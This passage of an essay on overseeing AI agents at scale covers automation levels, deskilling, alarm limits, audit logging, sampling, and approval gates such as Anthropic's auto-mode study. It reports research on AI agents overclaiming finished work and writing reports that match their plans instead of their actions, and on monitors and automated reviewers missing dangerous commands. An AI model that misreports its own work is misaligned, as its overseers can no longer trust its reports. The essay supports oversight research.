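These are sketches of possible designs, and the essay reports no experiment comparing them. They are easier to apply than the ten levels because each role lists what the user can do. A designer can also combine these powers differently, for example by giving an observer a pause button. The main difficulty for products acting at scale is that the essay defines the user as whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another AI agent. The user of a refund agent would usually be the customer, and the employee who supervises thousands of refunds has no role in the scheme. The designer therefore needs to list the customer's and the employee's powers separately.

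The essay also proposes a way to find out which level an agent has reached. Evaluators first run it on test tasks with no help. If it falls short of a set score, they run it again with a person giving approvals, then with a person giving advice, and so on until it passes. The least help the agent needs to pass is a measure of its capability more than of the autonomy its designers chose, but it gives them an upper limit on that autonomy. If an agent needs advice to reach the required score, it shouldn't run with only an approver.

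### Better in routine work, worse after a failure

The procedure of Parasuraman and colleagues works only if designers can predict how people will respond to each degree of automation (DOA). The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, later defended the meta-analysis. Three of the four researchers who wrote that paper had also worked on the meta-analysis. The lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, is that a higher degree of automation improves results while the automation works and makes them worse when it fails.

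The analysts ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by outcome, then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how closely the two rankings agree. Tau is 1 if every step up in automation goes with a higher outcome and −1 if every step up goes with a lower one.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | .509 |
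| Manual performance after it failed | 9 | −.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 |
| Workload, as people reported it | 12 | −.242 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of .509 means that the more automated of two conditions had better routine performance about three times in four, and a tau of −.337 means that it had worse performance after a failure about two times in three. Because the method uses only rankings, it doesn't show how much worse people did, so a designer can't use these numbers in an estimate of exposure.

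The evidence on failures is also fairly thin. Of the nine experiments that measured manual performance after a failure, five found that it got worse as automation increased, three found practically no effect and one found an improvement. For situation awareness, five experiments found a decline, four no effect and two an improvement. Both averages were significant at the usual 5% level in one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction (p = .031 and .049), but neither would have been in a two-sided test.

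In six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, the correlation was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for performance after a failure. The analysts suggest that choosing actions helps people keep track of the situation, so they cope worse with a failure when a machine has been choosing for them. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and two of the meta-analysis's authors had worked on both. The −.90 figure is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks, though it is still sensible to be careful when automation moves from analysis to choice.

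The meta-analysis also casts doubt on the common advice to choose a medium level of automation. The analysts found no threshold below which automation brought benefits without costs. They recommend instead that people who must be able to take over keep at least some part in choosing actions and carrying them out.

### The dispute over the nuclear control room

The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same predictions with licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. Eight crews ran test procedures on a system of pressure-relief valves, by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. During each test a valve stuck open, and the crew had to deal with it again when later disturbances hit the plant.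 Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the expected effects on workload or performance after the failure.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this wasn't a proper test, because the failure was in the valve, not in the computer helping the crew. A working aid could well make a broken valve easier to handle. They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, a questionnaire on how important various plant readings were. An experienced operator could answer it well without knowing whether a particular valve was open or closed. The study did not measure routine performance, so nobody could compare it with performance after the failure. Eight crews may also have been too few to reveal a real difference. The operators reported more trouble staying in the loop as automation increased,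 and Wickens and colleagues thought this deserved more weight.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion. When they added data from two more scenarios, the effects on response time and task performance were still far from significant (p = .78 and .70).

The argument resumed in 2024. One critic of the study accepted that the stuck valve resembled many real automation failures, but argued that crews who had already dealt with one would expect the next. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that some crews failed to find the remedy, closing a second valve, even after repeated exposure. Critics also pointed to a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation, 58% of which involved pilots losing track of the situation or being out of the loop. The list shows that the problem affects trained professionals, but not whether less automation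 would have been safer overall, because it leaves out the accidents that automation prevented.

Part of the disagreement is about whether anyone can measure situation awareness well enough to settle it. Critics of the field have called the concept invalid and cited findings that its measures correlate poorly with performance. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) rejects this criticism as a selective reading of the evidence.

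The laboratory experiments and the control-room study tested different kinds of failure on different kinds of people. With an AI agent, the most worrying failure is usually a mistake by the agent itself, as in the laboratory, but its supervisors may well be experienced staff, as in the control room, so no result from either setting transfers directly. A designer should treat poor recovery after a failure as a serious possibility and test for it with the real product and the people who will supervise it. Better displays may not be enough to prevent it. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found that greater transparency helped with single components but not with automation that carried out procedures.

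### Losing the skill to take over

Supervisors can also lose the skills they would need after a failure. Recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark suspected growths on the screen. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after.

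The study was observational, so something other than the doctors' skill may have changed. In the later period, examinations using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier rate without it. Perhaps the AI helped very little, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

If the loss of skill is real, it complicates the four-stage model. The AI only helped to analyse the image, and the doctors still made every decision. The meta-analysis suggests that automation does less damage when it is limited in this way. Yet people who stay in charge of decisions may keep their practice in deciding while getting worse at spotting what they need to decide about.

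People can also fail to acquire a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 mostly junior software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. In a quiz shortly after the task, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster either. The experiment didn't test whether the gap would persist.

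Automation at scale gives staff less practice and changes the kind they get. Someone on a refund team who used to settle 400 claims a week might see eight after automation, all ones the agent couldn't handle. New staff would start on the hardest claims without having learned on the easy ones. The company could give each person 20 ordinary claims a week to decide before seeing the agent's answer. At three minutes a claim, this would take an hour, and it would also let the company regularly compare the agent's decisions with the staff's.

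### Whether more automation must mean less control

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, treats human control and automation as separate dimensions rather than opposite ends of a single scale, so automating more of a task need not reduce people's control. A surgical robot is highly automated, yet it gives the surgeon finer control over an incision. An airbag is also highly automated but allows no control, because it must deploy too fast for anyone to intervene. Playing the piano involves a great deal of control and no automation, and a mousetrap has little of either. Shneiderman thinks designers should usually aim for high levels of both, especially in complex tasks that nobody fully understands.

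Shneiderman also warns against both too much automation and too much human control. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down, and the company neither described it in the manual nor trained pilots to override it. People with unlimited control can also make deadly mistakes, so aircraft have interlocks that prevent pilots from engaging reverse thrust before landing.

The case that high automation and high human control can coexist rests on examples, and it depends largely on what counts as control. Someone using an automatic camera controls the picture without controlling the exposure. Shneiderman similarly envisions regional centres that supervise thousands of cars and adjust road speeds to the weather. Staff there would have a lot of control over traffic but very little over any one car, and passengers would have hardly any control at all. A product that takes a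 million actions a day can combine high automation with high control, provided that control means setting goals and limits. The designer still has to decide who gets that control, and those people may lose the ability to do the work by hand, because setting speeds for a fleet gives them no practice at driving.

### What remains useful

Other critics would give up levels altogether. In their 2018 essay *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that researchers have refined the idea for decades without making it predict much in real workplaces. They point to the four experiments in the meta-analysis that didn't rely on students. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved in one, got worse in another and did not change in the other two.

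They also report that practitioners have tried levels and dropped them. Several airlines wrote policies around a fixed ladder of cockpit automation, then abandoned it because pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in whatever combination suits the flight. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes. When Jamieson and Skraaning helped plan highly automated nuclear plants, they needed to know whether operators should deal with many automated agents or with one that represented them all, and which crew member should do so, but research on levels offered no answer.

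Shneiderman quotes Sheridan's own remark in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, still defends the approach and argues that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others can address some of the doubts about its use in design.

The criticism of levels is most convincing when they are used to predict human performance. Levels and stages can still help a designer write down what a machine may do, as long as each function has its own entry with more than a number. An entry for disconnecting a phone line might read: "The program identifies overdue accounts and drafts the disconnection. A trained employee approves or rejects it. If nobody responds within two working days, the line stays connected and the case goes to a manager." This entry covers both thresholds because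 it specifies what happens when nobody acts and who finds out.

Mutlu suggests choosing between possible entries by considering how serious errors would be, how easily people can reverse them, how often the task comes up and how reliable the system is. The exposure inventory already contains most of this information. Mutlu treats frequency as a reason to automate more. At scale it is also a reason to automate less, because automating a frequent task saves more labour but lets a fault do more harm per minute. The degree of automation can also vary from case to case. A refund agent could pay claims under $20 by itself and ask for approval above that, although customers might learn to split larger claims to stay under the limit.

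The designer should also check whether people could take over. Suppose an agent handles 50,000 refunds a day and the company has 20 employees who can each process 80 a day. If the agent stops, they can process 1,600 refunds a day and the other 48,400 will have to wait. The employees would still be useful for finding the fault and picking out the most urgent refunds. A delay of a few days may be acceptable for refunds. If the payments were welfare benefits that people needed for food, the designer would have to arrange another fallback before automating this much, such as repeating each person's last correct payment until the system was working again.

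## Making actions and outputs visible

When a fault stops the refund agent, the 20 employees who take over need to see what it has been doing to find the cause. A customer whose claim the agent refused should also be able to find out that a machine made the decision, the reason for it, and how to contest it. An auditor may have to reconstruct the same decision a year later. Regulators, journalists and prospective customers can't examine individual claims, but they can use totals and reports of serious incidents.

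*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends a separate view for each role. A single view would probably bury operators in detail or leave auditors with too little. For an agent that handles 50,000 refund claims a day, the views might look like this:

| Who | What they need | How soon | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Current state, next action, uncertainty | Seconds to minutes | "4,100 claims in the last hour, twice the usual rate. Next payments go out at 14:00. The courier's data is three hours old, so 310 decisions are uncertain." |
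| Affected person | That a machine acted, why, how to contest it | With the decision | "Our automated system refused your refund because the courier recorded a delivery on 3 May. Reply to this message if you want an employee to review it." |
| Auditor | A record that allows reconstruction | Months or years later | The claim, the courier's record as it stood, the rule and the payment, all under one reference number |
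| Public | Totals and serious incidents | Every quarter, sooner after an incident | "The system decided 4.5 million claims. Customers appealed 40,000 refusals, and staff reversed 9,000 of them." |

### What operators should see

Operators can prevent a mistake only if they see the next action in time to stop it, so the agent in this example holds its payments until a fixed hour. An uncertainty estimate helps only if it matches the results. About nine in ten of the decisions the agent marks as 90% certain should be right, and staff can check this whenever they review a sample.

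Many designers would also show supervisors the system's plans and reasoning, hoping to help them catch more of its mistakes. The evidence that this helps is mixed. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes experiments by Fitri Trapsilyawati with 48 people with air traffic control experience. They managed simulated traffic with a program that recommended manoeuvres to keep aircraft apart. The program gave perfect advice for several blocks of trials, then recommended a manoeuvre that would have caused a conflict with another aircraft. An ordinary radar screen shows traffic from above, which makes conflicts in altitude hard to see. Half the participants also had a side view that showed altitudes.

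Participants with the side view did slightly better while the advice was right and much better when it first went wrong. They also answered more questions about the traffic correctly. The first-failure result is based on at most 24 responses per group, one per person, so a few people could have changed it noticeably. The side view showed the traffic itself but not the program's reasons for its advice. Wickens counts both kinds of information as transparency, but this experiment only supports giving supervisors the evidence they need to check a recommendation.

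Skraaning and Jamieson, however, found no benefit from transparency when automation carried out whole procedures. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) summarises several studies of how people oversee AI agents. In three of them, by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people found plain lists of an agent's actions cumbersome to check, and an interface designed to expose errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. Another study compared ways of supervising agents that operate a computer. The method affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than how well they corrected them. A display that mainly raises confidence could lead supervisors to approve the same mistakes with fewer doubts.

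Explanations also take time to read. If each one takes 20 seconds, a reviewer who handles 300 cases a day spends 100 minutes reading them. Wickens gave no workload figures, so the air traffic results don't show how much effort the side view added. For the refund agent, a sensible first version would show the courier's record next to the proposed decision and keep the agent's reasoning one click away. The company could then compare how many wrong proposals reviewers catch, and how long they take, with and without the reasoning on screen.

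### Alerts

Operators can't watch every display all the time, so the system has to draw their attention to some events. Process industries such as oil refining have detailed guidance on this, because operators who get too many alarms end up ignoring them. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. By this definition, Knight's unread emails should have been alarms, but a "refund paid" message isn't one, and neither is a warning about something nobody can change.

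The usual limits come from two documents. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the fourth edition of a guide known as EEMUA 191, comes from an association of companies that use engineering equipment. ISA-18.2 is a standard from the International Society of Automation. According to ABB, which makes control systems, EEMUA 191 allows less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Emerson, another manufacturer, lists somewhat looser targets, together with limits beyond which a plant should take action:

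| Measure, per operator where relevant | Target | Action limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | Under 288 | Over 432 |
| Average alarms per ten minutes | 1–2 | Over 3 |
| Ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms | Under 1% | Over 5% |
| Share of alarms with high priority | About 5% | Over 15% |
| Share from the ten most frequent alarms | Under 1% to about 5% | Over 20% |

One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day. If one operator at a time supervises the refund agent, the agent can raise an alert for fewer than 0.3% of its 50,000 daily claims. At most about seven of those alerts should have high priority. A rule that flagged 1% of claims would produce 500 alerts a day, above even Emerson's action limit.

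Correlated faults use up this allowance quickly. Suppose late courier data makes 4% of claims look suspicious. If the system sent one alert per suspicious claim, the operator would get about 14 every ten minutes. IChemE calls anything above ten in ten minutes an alarm flood, which ends only when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Because these alerts all have the same cause, the system should send a single alert that names the late data, keeps a running count of affected claims and explains what will happen if the operator does nothing.

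The industrial limits are maximums, because some alerts take a long time to deal with. If a suspicious refund takes eight minutes to investigate, an alert every ten minutes would take up 80% of the operator's shift. However, the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that meeting EEMUA 191 may require a tenfold reduction in alarms, and that organisations struggle to achieve this while preserving situation awareness. Events that don't need a response can go on a dashboard or in a daily summary, where the operator can still look them up.

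### What to log

An auditor who wants to know why the agent paid a claim needs a detailed entry for each action. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) propose broadly similar fields. Adapted for refunds, with a few additions, a usable entry might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Reference number shared with other systems | R-88213 |
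| Times | Proposed 10:02:11, paid 14:00:03 |
| Who asked | Customer 4471, through the chat agent |
| Proposed action, with exact values | Refund $40 to the card used for the order |
| Information used | The courier's record as it stood at 10:02 |
| Rule, version and outcome | Refund policy 12: allowed |
| Permission and approval | Limit $50, no approval needed; otherwise who approved, when, and what they saw |
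| Software versions | The model, instructions and tools in use |
| Earlier attempts | $400 proposed at 10:01, blocked by the limit |
| Result, from the payment processor | $40 paid, confirmation 7F31 |
| Later changes | Any reversal, override or appeal |

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains why exact values and earlier attempts matter in a log. A log of every database query can still be nearly useless if it omits what the agent asked for and what came back. An auditor who sees only the final, successful action can't tell whether the agent got it right the first time or kept changing its request until a version got past the controls.

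Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a field the log leaves out, nobody can tell from the log whether the system obeyed the rule, however many events the log contains. Designers should therefore write down the rules first and check that the log has every field those rules depend on. Checking each action beforehand and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, a small delay for most products. A customer waiting for a refund wouldn't notice it, but a program that places 1,000 orders a second would normally place eight in that time.

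### Why an agent's own account is not enough

Many AI agents end a task with a summary of what they did, and people may rely on it instead of a log. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested such summaries in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents running on twelve AI models to review collections of files, then compared each report with the record of what the agent had opened. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

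In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading. Most of these reports claimed the review was complete, and the rest didn't mention that it wasn't. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The experiment covered only file reviews, and newer models may do better. But users have noticed the same problem elsewhere. Misreported actions made up 10.3% of the user-reported failures in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026).

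Even an accurate summary leaves out most of what an agent did. In 5,851 real programming sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' final reports referred to about one action in eleven. The further an agent strayed from its original plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than what it had done. The study doesn't give a reliable rate of false claims, because its automated checker accepted agents' claims far more often than a human reader did.

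An agent's explanation of its reasons has the same weakness, since the model that made the decision also generates the explanation. The explanation can differ from the decision, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note from earlier research. Proposals differ on whether to log reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to log it, including rejected plans, while *Agent Flight Recorder* deliberately excludes it. Reasoning can help developers trace a fault, so it is worth keeping in a separate field, but nobody should treat it as proof of what happened. If the agent writes that it refused a claim because the parcel had arrived, the auditor still has to check the courier's record.

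Logs can be incomplete too, especially if the agent's own software writes them. Companies often protect logs with signatures and hash chains, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it, so that later changes show up. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that these methods protect existing entries but can't reveal an action that was never logged. Zhao cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications, in which a hash chain in the agent's own software caught none and a log outside that software caught them all.

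The refund company already has a second record, because its payment processor lists every payment. Comparing that list with the agent's log each night would reveal payments missing from the log and log entries with no matching payment. One confirmed payment without approval would disprove a public claim that a person approves every refund. To support the claim, Zhao argues, the company needs an independent record of every payment and evidence that each one was approved.

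### Auditing by sample

Matching the lists shows whether a payment happened, but someone still has to judge whether it was right. Nobody can do that for 50,000 claims a day, so auditors review a random sample. If a share *p* of actions is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen actions contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When a sample contains no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

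With no errors in 300 reviews, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 wrong actions in a million. This bound hardly depends on the total number of actions, as long as the sample is a small part of it. One error in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they miss half, the bound with no errors found doubles to about 2%.

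The same calculation gives the number of reviews needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one error:

| Share of actions wrong | Wrong actions in a million | Reviews needed | Time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 29 | 1.5 hours |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 | 15 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 150 hours |
| 0.001% | 10 | About 300,000 | 15,000 hours |

Random sampling therefore reveals widespread faults quickly and rare ones slowly. If a fault affects 4% of claims, a reviewer who checks 100 random claims a day has a 98% chance of seeing it on the first day. A fault that affects one claim in 10,000 would take an average of 100 days to turn up, and by then the agent would have made about 500 such mistakes. That might be acceptable if each mistake costs $40, but not if each one sends a customer's home address to a stranger.

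Auditors can catch some rare, severe errors by picking out high-risk cases to review. Suppose 50 of the day's 50,000 claims are for more than $1,000. A random sample of 100 would include one of them about every ten days, whereas reviewing all 50 would take two and a half hours a day. The company still needs the random sample, because it may not know in advance which claims are risky. It should keep the two sets of results separate when estimating the overall error rate, since large claims may go wrong more often than others. It also has to keep sampling after each update, because the update may introduce faults that weren't there when earlier samples were taken.

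### Identifying agents

People outside a company may not know that they have dealt with an agent, let alone who runs it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed agent identifiers as one remedy. An identifier could show only that an agent took part, or it could point to a particular agent and link to a card listing its permissions and the people responsible for it. If someone reported a financial scam, a regulator could use the second kind to trace the agent and ask the company running it to investigate or shut it down.

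Chan and colleagues combined identifiers with real-time monitoring and activity logs. Monitoring suits clear violations, such as an agent exceeding its spending limit, and can combine signals from many agents whose behaviour looks harmless individually. Logs let investigators examine harm that nobody recognised at the time. All three measures work best when a company runs the agents for its users, since people who run agents on their own computers can avoid the measures more easily.

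Few companies had put much of this into practice by the end of 2025. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, looked for public information on 30 widely used agents. For 21 of them, they found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Developers of seven agents had published stable technical details that websites could use to recognise the agents, while six agents presented themselves as ordinary browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests so that the receiving site could verify where they came from.

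Ten of the agents gave users detailed records of their actions along with their reasoning. Another six showed summarised reasoning, which is less reliable than a record of actions, but no detailed records of the tools used. Developers also said little about safety in general, with no public information for 135 of the index's 240 safety entries. The researchers didn't test the agents, and only four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments, so some agents may have had undocumented features.

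### The EU's database of platform decisions

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict content. Platforms also file each statement in a public database, without personal data, and record whether they used automation. In September 2026 the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed about 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days, or nearly 15,000 a minute. Platforms had classified 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

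That percentage reveals little about social media, because a few marketplaces dominate the totals. Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month, according to *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a website that summarises the data. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined 630 million statements from eight large social platforms in the second half of 2025. They compared these with the platforms' own reports, which should have covered the same decisions. The table shows actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms:

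| Platform | Own report (millions) | EU database (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.81 | 183.87 |
| TikTok | 258.69 | 169.18 |
| YouTube, excluding adverts | 29.95 | 0.17 |
| X | 20.87 | None |

The entries on automation were also inconsistent. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their statements as fully automated. X marked practically all of its decisions as made without automation. Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible because the decisions came on the same day as the content. Some platforms were also slow to file their statements, with a median delay of 30.9 days for X and 17.6 for TikTok, compared with practically zero for LinkedIn.

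Outsiders found these contradictions because they had two records to compare, although comparing them doesn't show which is right. The reports also show why it matters which totals a company publishes. YouTube reported that its automated moderation of users' content was 98.9% accurate but found only 0.15% of violations (its recall). If only one item in 100 breaks the rules, a filter that finds nothing is still 99% accurate. The refund company should likewise publish wrong refusals and wrong payments separately.

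Platforms often give reasons that are too vague to help anyone judge a decision. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) tested 25 statements from different platforms against ten questions that a decision record should answer. In 18 of the statements, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, so another reader might reach a somewhat different count. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) also describes most explanations as generic.

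The database format also has no field for how to challenge a decision, though the notice sent to the user must include that information. Users can take some disputes to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes one whose decisions are non-binding, although platforms must engage with it in good faith. A customer who is refused a refund would similarly need to know the specific fact behind the refusal, such as the courier's delivery date, and how to reach someone who can reverse it.

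### Limits on disclosure

Keeping these records also creates a risk of surveillance. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over much of what a person does, records about the agent become records about the person, which companies or governments could use to monitor that person. Deleting records early reduces this risk but makes it harder to investigate harm that develops slowly. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how many records each party can see and in how much detail. The public might see totals, and researchers might see records without names. An investigator could get identifiable records of a particular case after showing a compelling need.

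Designers can also store less in the first place. The log entries in Zhao's example contain a fingerprint of each email attachment instead of the attachment itself. An auditor who obtains the file elsewhere can confirm that it is the one the agent sent. But if every copy is gone, nobody can recover its contents from the fingerprint.

Keeping more records doesn't always produce better ones. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which most of those who had seen record-keeping for accountability change their organisation thought the change was positive, but some described colleagues falsifying records or adjusting what they recorded and when. Detailed explanations can also help people cheat. To limit this, the refund company can tell customers which fact decided their claim without revealing what triggers a check.

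For the refund agent, a reasonable compromise would be to keep payment details, rule versions and approvals for as long as customers can bring a legal claim. The company could delete conversation text after a few months unless a dispute is open. Auditors would then have to finish reviewing each sample before the company deletes the conversations in it.

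## Deciding which actions need approval, and from whom

Most mistakes show up in logs and samples only after they have happened. To prevent a mistake, a person or a program must be able to refuse the action first. An approval gate is a point where the system waits for a person or an automated reviewer to approve an action. The refund company has far too many claims for employees to approve each one, so it has to decide which actions need approval and who is competent to give it.

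### Five arrangements, and what silence means

Reviewers go home, fall ill and ignore messages, so each arrangement needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers.

| Arrangement | How it works | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to each action | The system proposes an action and waits | Nothing happens, and work piles up |
| Consent to a plan | A person approves a list of steps, which the system then carries out | Nothing starts, but after approval no step waits |
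| Veto window | The system announces an action and takes it after a set time unless someone objects | The action goes ahead |
| Monitoring with interruption | The system acts while a person watches and can stop it | The system carries on |
| Automated reviewer | A second program approves or blocks each action | The designer chooses; blocking is the cautious default |

Requiring approval for each action is safe when the action can safely wait. In an example from *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that need to contact people, an agent asks to restart a company's live servers and pauses until someone approves. A refund for a missing parcel can also wait, but the courier may find the parcel before the approval arrives. The system should therefore check the facts again before acting on a late approval.

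Approving a plan takes less effort than approving each step, and a person who sees all the steps together may notice a problem that no single step reveals. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists plan approval among the ways to interrupt users less often. But plans can be vague. For example, a plan to "remove old accounts" doesn't specify which accounts. Agents also often stray from their plans, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found. The plan should list exact targets and limits, and the system should ask for approval again before going beyond them.

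A veto window works only if someone reads the notices in time. If staff leave at 5 p.m. and the agent opens a four-hour window for a payment at 6 p.m., the payment goes out at 10 p.m. before anyone has seen it. The clock should run only while a reviewer is on duty. Even then, a reviewer who needs a minute per notice can read only 60 an hour, so if the agent sends 100 an hour, 40 actions will take effect each hour without review.

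### How people supervise coding agents

The most detailed evidence on how people use these arrangements comes from software development. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

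Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence of vigilance. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). Another 17% of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who no longer get approval prompts also have to interrupt to say anything, so interruptions would probably have risen even if users had paid no more attention. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

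The same study estimated the risk of 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Claude, the company's AI model, scored each action from 1 (no consequences if it goes wrong) to 10 (substantial harm). The vast majority scored low. The earlier estimate that 0.8% of agent actions are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, also comes from this study. About 80% of the actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex.

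These figures are rough. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying records, and Claude often couldn't distinguish real actions from simulated ones. It also tended to overestimate human involvement, so the true share of actions with human involvement is probably below 73%. Scoring actions one at a time misses harm that builds up over several steps. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where work is unusually easy to test and undo. The 0.8% figure is therefore a poor guide for a refund company, whose agent mostly sends money to people who may not return it.

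### The August 2026 experiment

Anthropic stopped asking most Claude Code users for approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that users had been approving 97% of permission prompts, and argues that many were clicking by reflex. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented to them.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove carelessness. If 99 in 100 prompts are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they have spotted a danger. How often people turned the prompts off is more informative. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer).

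Turning off approval prompts can let agents damage files unchecked. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent had automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed the user too little, such as the name of a script but not what it would do.

To measure how well people check permission prompts, Anthropic used a research vendor to hire 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because the vendor had changed only the text. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated reviewer, auto mode, blocked 937 of the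 same commands (89%).

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The automated reviewer's rate didn't change with the length of the session. Fatigue therefore explains only part of why testers approved dangerous commands. These figures suggest that reviewers would still approve about five in six dangerous commands even if a company cut the number of prompts enough to keep them fresh.

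By the published counts, the testers would have added little to the automated reviewer. They refused only six of the 116 commands that it allowed, while it blocked 800 that a tester approved. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, six more than the reviewer alone. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers should have refused about 16 of the 116. They refused fewer, so the commands that the reviewer missed were also harder than average for people to catch. A designer who multiplies the two miss rates, which assumes independent mistakes, will therefore overestimate the protection that a second reviewer gives.

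### How far the result reaches

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because fewer interruptions make its product more useful. It reports that among its business customers, people who used auto mode shipped about 25% more code changes. The design of the experiment also favoured the program. The program's only task was to find dangerous actions, while the testers were trying to write software and didn't know that anyone was measuring their refusals. Their situation resembles that of a busy programmer, but perhaps not that of a clerk whose whole job is to check refunds.

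The testers were also working in an environment built for the study, so their own projects weren't at risk. Anthropic partly answers this objection with data from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also relies on an AI model's grading of the harm.

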